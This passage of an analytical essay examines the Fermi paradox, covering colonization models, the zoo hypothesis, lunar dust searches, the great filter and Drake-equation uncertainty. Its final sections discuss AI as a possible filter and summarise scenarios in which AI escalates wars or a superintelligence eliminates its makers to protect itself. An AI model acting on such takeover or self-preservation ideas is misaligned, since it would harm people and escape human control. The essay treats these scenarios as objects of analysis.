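One of them involves gamma-ray bursts, extremely energetic explosions that could cause mass extinctions across much of the galaxy at once, setting back evolution on many planets. Civilizations would then all be young, but hardly the same age. A lead of 50 million years, less than a tenth of the time since animals appeared on Earth, would give a civilization enough time to cross the galaxy even on Crawford's slower timetable. Ćirković also allows that some regions might escape the bursts.

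Another proposal is that self-replicating machines destroy young civilizations, perhaps by homing in on their radio transmissions. Only one reckless or malevolent civilization would have to build them, and Brin thought this was one of only two hypotheses that fitted both the observations and the standard. We have been transmitting for little more than a century, so a machine more than about 60 light-years away could not yet have detected our signals and reached us. The idea is hard to refute, but it assumes that somebody's machines have spread through the galaxy, so its proponents must explain why those machines did nothing with the Solar System in the meantime.

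A danger that every civilization faces, such as a technology they all discover before starflight (artificial intelligence is a popular candidate), is a weaker kind of common cause, because each civilization still has its own chance of surviving it. If the danger killed all but one in a million, 10,000 of the 10 billion would survive.

### Can short-lived civilizations colonize the galaxy?

In both 2000 and 2026, Crawford assumed that civilizations last 1,000 years, but his argument requires some of them to keep colonizing for millions of years. Whether both can be true depends on what exactly lasts 1,000 years.

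In *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox in terms of the Drake formula*, the astronomer Prantzos (2020) takes the lifetime L to cover a civilization together with all its colonies. The civilization's reach is then the speed of its settlement front multiplied by L, and the volume it can settle grows as the cube of L. At Crawford's faster front speed, 2% of the speed of light, a civilization that lasts 1,000 years reaches 20 light-years. No civilization with that lifetime could fill the galaxy, however many tried.

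Suppose instead that 1,000 years is the average life of the society on one world, and that its colonies can outlive it. A birth-death model, the kind biologists use for family lines, shows what follows. It is only an illustration, in which colonies die independently and never run out of places to settle. Let each colony found new ones at a rate λ and die at a rate μ, and let x be the probability that a line starting from one colony eventually dies out. Either the colony dies first, or it founds another, and then both lines have to die out:

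$$x = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,x^2$$

The chance that a line of colonies dies out is μ/λ if the founding rate, λ, exceeds the death rate, μ, and one otherwise. On Crawford's faster timetable, with 400 years of preparation and 100 of travel, a colony would found another every 500 years, or two on average in its 1,000 years. The line then has an even chance of never dying out. Nearly all the risk comes at the start, because once ten colonies are alive, the chance that the line ends is about one in a thousand. On the slower timetable, a colony founds another only every 5,100 years, so most colonies die before founding any and the line is certain to die out. Such a line founds an average of a quarter of a colony in total.

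So worlds that last 1,000 years could sustain colonization for millions, but only if each founds new colonies before it dies. Crawford was right that even if each colony waited 5,000 years to found others, the time needed to cross the galaxy would still be short compared with the galaxy's age. But the delay matters a great deal if colonies do not last that long. And if one war or one fatal idea could kill every colony in a line, having many colonies would offer less protection than the model suggests.

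Even if every civilization eventually died out, some might have reached the Solar System first. If one civilization arose each year and every one spread 20 light-years before it vanished, about nine would have reached the Sun since the Earth formed, using Prantzos's dimensions for the galaxy. If only one in a hundred spread at all, probably none would have reached it. Short lifetimes can explain why no other civilization occupies the Solar System today, but on the optimistic figures one may well have left something here.

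### No wish to leave

Old civilizations may lose interest in expansion. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Nielsen 2017) quotes Sagan and Newman, who imagined a society whose members had become practically immortal. Immortals would have to control their numbers strictly, and a starship would be more dangerous than home. If caution is inherited, selection would gradually remove everybody who lacked a passion for the longest possible life, leaving a civilization with "a profound commitment to stasis". This argument is better than a guess about alien tastes because it offers a mechanism that might operate in many places.

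Even if long life makes people avoid risk, that would keep a civilization at home only if it affected everyone. Nielsen objects that some people seek out danger, and that if only 1% of humanity wanted to explore the universe, there would be seventy million explorers. Immortals could also send machines instead of taking the risk themselves. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) argues that long-lived, patient decision-makers have the most to gain from sending them. Self-replicating probes could build industry around another star and send home the results of research that takes enormous amounts of experiment or computation. For somebody who can wait, the return on the first probe could be overwhelming. That assumes stable property rights over centuries, which is a big assumption, but long life seems at least as likely to encourage colonization as to prevent it.

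Drake suggested that civilizations might stay at home for fear that colonies beyond their control could one day attack them. Distance would make any colony hard to govern, so every civilization might have this fear. But a government that feared armed neighbours would also have a reason to claim the nearby stars before anyone else did.

Newman and Sagan also argued, as Nautilus recounts, that a civilization cannot be both long-lived and rapidly expanding, so any that tried to take over the galaxy would perish before they finished. If aggression drives both expansion and self-destruction, the civilizations that expand would also be the ones that destroy themselves. But expansion need not be rapid or aggressive, and once a civilization has settled several stars, a war on one planet would no longer destroy it.

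Most of these explanations commit what the astronomer Jason Wright calls the monocultural fallacy. One example, given in Nautilus, is the assumption that "all members of all extraterrestrial species will avoid colonizing behaviors forever". Every faction of every civilization would have to agree to this in every generation. A single lapse would undermine the explanation, because the colonists who left would take their own attitudes with them.

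### The zoo hypothesis

The astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973 that other civilizations know about us and have chosen to leave us alone, as the wardens of a nature reserve leave the animals. They might do so for ethical reasons or out of prudence. This zoo hypothesis would explain why settlers repeatedly chose not to colonize the Earth.

The zoo hypothesis also requires civilizations that evolved separately to agree. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), Crawford and Schulze-Makuch pointed out that they would all have to adopt the same rules, and might have to keep them for billions of years. Agreement among our neighbours would not be enough. Stars orbit the galaxy at different rates, so the Sun's neighbours change, and the rules would have to hold almost everywhere.

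Less agreement would be needed if the first civilization to spread imposed its rules on all later ones, an idea that goes back to the radio engineer Ronald Bracewell. One decision would then replace billions, and the formula for independent choices would no longer apply. But this civilization would have to remain united for longer than animals have existed on Earth, across a galaxy that a message takes 100,000 years to cross.

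The physicist Amri Wandel suggested instead that other civilizations care only about technological societies, so they need to hide from us for only a few centuries, or a few thousand years at most. That makes hiding easier, but it doesn't explain why nobody settled the Earth in the four billion years before there was anyone to hide from.

The keepers might also be detectable. The novelist James Cambias, quoted by Centauri Dreams, argues that any civilization able to run such a reserve would emit heat and radiation that the reserve's inhabitants could detect, and would have to mark the boundary to keep other travellers out. The argument about heat and radiation works against keepers who use the power of a whole star, but a small automatic station among the asteroids would be much harder to notice.

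Crawford has moved between these positions. In 2000 he thought the zoo hypothesis could work only if civilizations were few. In 2024 he and Schulze-Makuch concluded that the answer was "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that civilizations are extremely rare or absent. They kept the zoo hypothesis because they found the other ways of reconciling a crowded galaxy with the silence even less convincing. In June 2026 Crawford again called it the most plausible of these explanations, but added that it too seems incompatible with common civilizations, because expecting many of them to obey the same rules is the monocultural fallacy. He concluded that the optimistic solutions to the Drake equation are misplaced, probably because one or more of the biological steps is very improbable.

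This seems right for a zoo run by thousands of independent civilizations. It is harder to dismiss a zoo run by one or a few, and Crawford still thinks that possibility is worth testing.

### Looking for what a zoo could not hide

A radio search can succeed only if somebody was transmitting at the right time. Artefacts in the Solar System could date from any time in its 4.5-billion-year history, so they might reveal short-lived civilizations, if any existed. Crawford wants to look for artefacts as well as for signals and giant structures. Civilizations careful to hide from us, as in the zoo hypothesis, would presumably not leave artefacts for us to find.

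In the 1990s the astronomer Alexey Arkhipov suggested that spacefaring civilizations inevitably produce debris, and that some of it drifts between the stars. Collisions would grind up abandoned structures, and starlight would push the smallest fragments out of their home systems. Some would land on the Moon, where there is no weather to destroy them. Crawford points out that a quarantine around the Earth might not stop these "Arkhipov particles", including those from civilizations that had never heard of us.

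*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, including Crawford, 2026) examines what a search of lunar soil could establish. Most interstellar grains would hit the Moon fast enough to melt or vaporize. But the pressure of sunlight cancels much of the Sun's gravity on grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius, and a few, at best about 0.3% of the flow, arrive slowly enough to survive. Impacts then stir them into the soil, so a cubic metre holds a sample of what fell over some 3.5 billion years.

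If a complete search of that cubic metre found nothing, it would rule out an average release of more than about a tenth of the Earth's mass in long-lived artificial dust per Sun-like star over ten billion years. This assumes that every surviving grain is still recognizable and that the search misses none. The Apollo missions together brought back at most about a third of a cubic metre, and present laboratories cannot examine a full cubic metre grain by grain.

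The limit is very loose. Humanity sends about 100 kilograms of hardware a year out of the Solar System, mostly as whole spacecraft. A billion years at that rate would total about five trillion times less than the limit. Even if one star in ten has hosted a civilization, as on Crawford's optimistic figures, finding no artificial grains in a cubic metre of soil would count against them only if each had turned about one Earth mass into escaping dust. A galaxy full of modest civilizations would therefore go undetected, whether or not they were hiding. Screening a tenth of a square kilometre of soil, which future lunar mines might do, would tighten the limit by a factor of a hundred thousand. Finding a single grain that was clearly artificial and clearly not ours would be far more informative than any such limit, because it would refute the claim that nobody else has ever existed.

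Crawford's other test concerns living planets, which would also be hard to hide. One planet like the Earth might produce dozens of technological species in succession over a billion years or more. If telescopes found many rich biospheres but no technology, this would hint that somebody was concealing it. It would fit equally well with the view that complex life seldom leads to technology, and Crawford thinks people may eventually have to send probes to those planets to find out. In 2024 he and Schulze-Makuch hoped that humanity might learn within half a century whether the zoo hypothesis is right or there are no other civilizations. By 2026 he expected the whole programme of exploration to take decades, and perhaps centuries.

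## The great filter, and what the silence says about AI

If nobody is hiding from us, something stops almost every lifeless planet from producing a civilization that spreads visibly through space. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) named this obstacle and asked how much of it humanity has already passed, since any part still ahead threatens us.

### Behind us or ahead

Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to visible expansion: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our current level of civilization, and colonization on a vast scale. As far as anyone can see, none of the galaxy's 100 billion or so other stars has gone through all nine. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance, about 100 would have succeeded, and seeing none would be very odd. The combined probability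 therefore has to be around one in 100 billion or less. Because the probabilities multiply, no single step has to be that unlikely; four steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance each would be enough.

Hanson put the figure far lower, at about one in 10^22. He counted every star in the visible universe because he expected expanding civilizations to cross between galaxies, whereas Crawford's argument depends only on our galaxy.

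The silence limits the combined probability of the steps, but we can't tell from it which steps are improbable. Crawford's answer, that civilizations are rare, places them in our biological past, while self-destruction would place at least one in our future. If one star in a thousand produced a civilization like ours, the galaxy would have had 100 million of them, and each could have had only about one chance in 100 million of expanding. If only one star in 100 billion gets as far as we have, the remaining steps could be easy. Hanson thought most of the filter was biological. He allowed that perhaps only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological collapse, but he thought this unlikely, and it would still leave most of his filter unexplained.

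The history of life on Earth is a limited guide to which steps were hard. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the two hardest take about 14 minutes each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, on any planet that has produced observers, even a very improbable step must have happened fast enough to leave time for the others. The early fossils that made Crawford optimistic about microbes in 2000 therefore don't show that life starts easily.

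### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, an essay with the same title as Crawford's article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have started on millions of others, so the origin of life could not be the filter. The improbable step would have to come later, and might still be ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, because they would rule out more of the steps we have already passed.

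An example with invented probabilities shows how large the effect might be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the main filter is the origin of life, a 30% chance that it lies between microbes and animals, a 10% chance that it lies between animals and technology, and a 10% chance that it lies ahead. Suppose also that microbes had a 20% chance of arising on Mars if life starts easily, and practically none if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the discovery under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

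| Where the main filter lies | Before looking | Mars is sterile | Independent microbes | Independent animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Microbes to animals | 30% | 27% | 60% | 0% |
| Animals to technology | 10% | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 9% | 20% | 50% |

Finding microbes on Mars would double the probability that the filter is ahead, and finding animals would raise it fivefold. A sterile Mars would lower it by only about one percentage point, so Bostrom's good news would be small. The bad news also depends on Martian life having started independently of life on Earth. Hanson points out that if life had spread from one planet to the other, we would learn little about how easily it starts.

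In 2000, Crawford expected the galaxy to be teeming with microbes. The awkward consequence, as with finding microbes on Mars, is that a filter is more likely to lie ahead of us.

Bostrom also thought the most likely future filter was a technology that almost every civilization discovers and almost none survives. A collapse that set a civilization back a thousand years would only delay it, and some civilizations would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck. His list of risks to humanity included superintelligent AI with destructive goals, nuclear war, engineered disease and permanent totalitarian rule.

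### Honest ranges in the Drake equation

Bostrom and Hanson both treat the silence as needing a special explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the silence seems surprising only because people use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, as if they were certain of it.

Their toy example has nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilization arising at a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of none is about 4 in 10^44. But if a computer repeatedly draws all nine factors at random from that range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws. The average is still 100 civilizations because a minority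 of draws produce very crowded galaxies.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues let most factors vary by one to three powers of ten, and the lifetime of a civilization vary from 100 years to 10 billion. They gave the origin of life a far wider range, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten around a rate of one origin per habitable planet. Nobody knows how large a molecule had to assemble by chance, and the odds fall exponentially with its size. The average result was 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but there was a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead drew the factors at random from published estimates, those chances were 30% and 10%.

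They then took the silence into account. Failing to detect signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% only to 53%, but the absence of any settlement here raises it to 99.6%. This supports Crawford's decision to base his argument on the lack of visitors rather than on radio silence.

They also concluded that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. When a product of several factors turns out smaller than expected, the estimate of the most uncertain factor should usually fall the most. Accounting for the silence lowered their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowered their median estimate of a civilization's lifetime by a factor of two at most.

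The 52% comes almost entirely from what Sandberg and colleagues assumed about the origin of life. They gave even odds that the rate is below one per planet, and made the range so wide that nearly every lower value means an empty galaxy. If life arose on every habitable planet and the other ranges stayed the same, the chance that we are alone would be only about 10%. They acknowledge this, and call their result a statement about our knowledge. They also accept that their argument stops being reassuring about extinction if the uncertainty about past steps is less than about seven powers of ten, or if the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable is radically uncertain too. Independent life on Mars would rule out most of the low values for the origin of life, so their argument doesn't remove Bostrom's worry.

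They also treat the factors as independent. They cite Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel, who showed that strong enough correlations affect the great filter argument. They tested two possible causes of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects.

### Humanity's early date

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues looked for evidence in the date humans appeared. If life must get through n hard steps, its chance of completing them by time t grows as t^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times more likely to produce a civilization than one that stays habitable for five billion. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so nearly all civilizations ought to arise long after ours.

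The team's explanation is that latecomers will have nowhere to evolve, because "grabby" civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent others from arising there. From fitting this model to the data, the team estimated that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they expand at close to the speed of light, so their light gets here only shortly before they do, and because we could not have evolved in a place they had already reached.

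In this picture, the universe has many civilizations, but the Milky Way may have only ours. Each grabby civilization would eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies, so very few galaxies ever produce one. Quieter civilizations could be more common, but only if few of them turn grabby. To expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, the chance of a quiet civilization turning grabby must be below about one in 10,000. If humanity's own chance is much higher than that, ours is probably the only civilization the galaxy has ever had.

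How early humans are depends on whether planets around small stars are habitable. Flares or the loss of their atmospheres might make these planets barren, and then our appearing now would be less surprising. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's, when it might, for instance, evolve on ocean worlds. Nobody knows whether it can, so the estimate of how much of the universe aliens already occupy is much less certain than its narrow range suggests.

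### AI as the filter

Crawford mentions great filters once in his 2026 paper, citing Hanson, as obstacles that might lie between complex life and technology. He does not attribute the silence to AI. He remarks that non-biological entities might be more common than the species that made them, which would mean more potential visitors and make their absence harder to explain.

Other writers drew the connection with AI, one of them before Crawford's 2000 article. In an online exchange in September 1996, Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead, and that everything would collapse unless benevolent AIs could contain ruthless systems. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter* that a filter ahead would leave humanity one chance in 10^20 of ever expanding.

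The radio astronomer Michael Garrett gives the fullest version of the idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that every technological civilization develops AI early on, and superintelligent AI soon afterwards. Settling other planets takes longer because it faces limits of energy, materials and biology that software doesn't. Until a civilization has settled other planets, a single disaster can end it. Rival groups might give AI systems control of weapons, and the systems' fast decisions might escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and eliminate them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

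Garrett infers that civilizations stay detectable for only 100 to 200 years. Using optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, he gets N ≈ 0.01 L, which gives one or two civilizations in the galaxy at any time. Radio searches would very probably miss so few.

But the same figures imply that a new civilization arises every century, or about 100 million over ten billion years. By the calculation used earlier for independent choices, fewer than about one in 30 million could have left anything that expanded across the galaxy. Garrett gives reasons to think AI is dangerous, but none to think it would prevent expansion so reliably. He also notes that many biologists prefer biological factors many orders of magnitude smaller. With those values, the galaxy would be empty anyway, and AI would not be needed to explain the silence.

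### Where are the machines?

A more basic objection is that an AI that destroys its makers would still exist afterwards. Hanson wrote that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly superintelligence "because that should be visible". The blogger Gregory Lewis developed this remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). If hostile AIs commonly replaced their makers and spread, we would see them or they would already have wiped us out. Lewis argued that the more someone believes the filter is ahead, the less they should believe that expanding AI is the main danger.

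"Visible" may be too strong, since in the grabby aliens model a fast enough expansion could go unseen until it arrived. But machines from our own galaxy should have reached Earth long ago, as Crawford argues colonists should have. The selection effect of our having evolved on an untouched Earth weakens the evidence from their absence equally for machines and colonists. Garrett concedes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy.

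Garrett has an answer if the disaster comes early. If AI weapons started a nuclear war before any AI could run an industrial economy by itself, the war would destroy both the makers and their machines. AI would then be one more route to self-destruction, with the usual difficulty that it explains the silence only if almost no civilization escapes it.

The other possibility is that an AI survives but stays quiet. According to *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed in 2024 that machines might not expand because evolution did not shape them. The post objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators is unlikely to be so passive afterwards. That seems generally right, though an AI might kill to protect itself and have no further goals.

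*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a forum post, suggests that a powerful AI might instead keep its civilization alive but small, mostly by coercion. This avoids part of the monocultural fallacy, since one ruler with enough power could stop every faction on a planet from leaving, but it doesn't explain why AIs built on millions of planets would all do this.

*Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) proposes that accelerating technology shortens the period in which searches can detect a civilization. This would help explain the lack of signals, but not the lack of visitors. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's 2026 proposal that humans want to expand largely for prestige, and that AI would be too rational to do so. The paper accepts this account of human motives but argues that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to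 preserve knowledge or observe rare biospheres would have good reason to send out quiet probes and archives. If so, the place to look for them is the Solar System, where Crawford already wants people to search for artefacts.

### Danger without an explanation

Whether AI explains the silence is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Lewis gave an example in which a planet has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and that life has only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. In that case, AI would probably kill us even though it contributed almost nothing to the filter.

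*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the silence is reassuring because AI catastrophes elsewhere should have left something for us to see. A commenter replied that humanity may already have passed the filter. If so, there were no earlier civilizations for AI to destroy, and the silence cannot show that AI is safe.

Suppose the expected number of other civilizations in the galaxy's history is 0.01. If AI wipes out 10% of civilizations and leaves no successor, and the rest expand, the chance of seeing no expanding civilization is 99.1%. If AI wipes out 90%, the chance is 99.9%. An observer who sees an empty galaxy therefore learns almost nothing about which figure is right. The silence is even weaker evidence about whether an AI would turn on its makers and expand in their place, because the galaxy would fill up whichever of them expanded. Only people who are already confident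 that civilizations are common can infer much about AI from the silence, and they should infer that something stops both the makers and their machines from expanding.

The self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist, points firmly towards a filter ahead. Katja Grace applied it in *sia says ai is no big threat*. The galaxy might have had 100 million civilizations at our stage if the filter is ahead, but perhaps only one if it is behind, so the rule multiplies the odds of a filter ahead by 100 million. That is enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. The argument relies on our existence rather than on the silence. Even under this rule, the threat would not be an AI that takes over and spreads, because, as Grace points out, an AI explosion on that scale requires the whole filter to be behind us.
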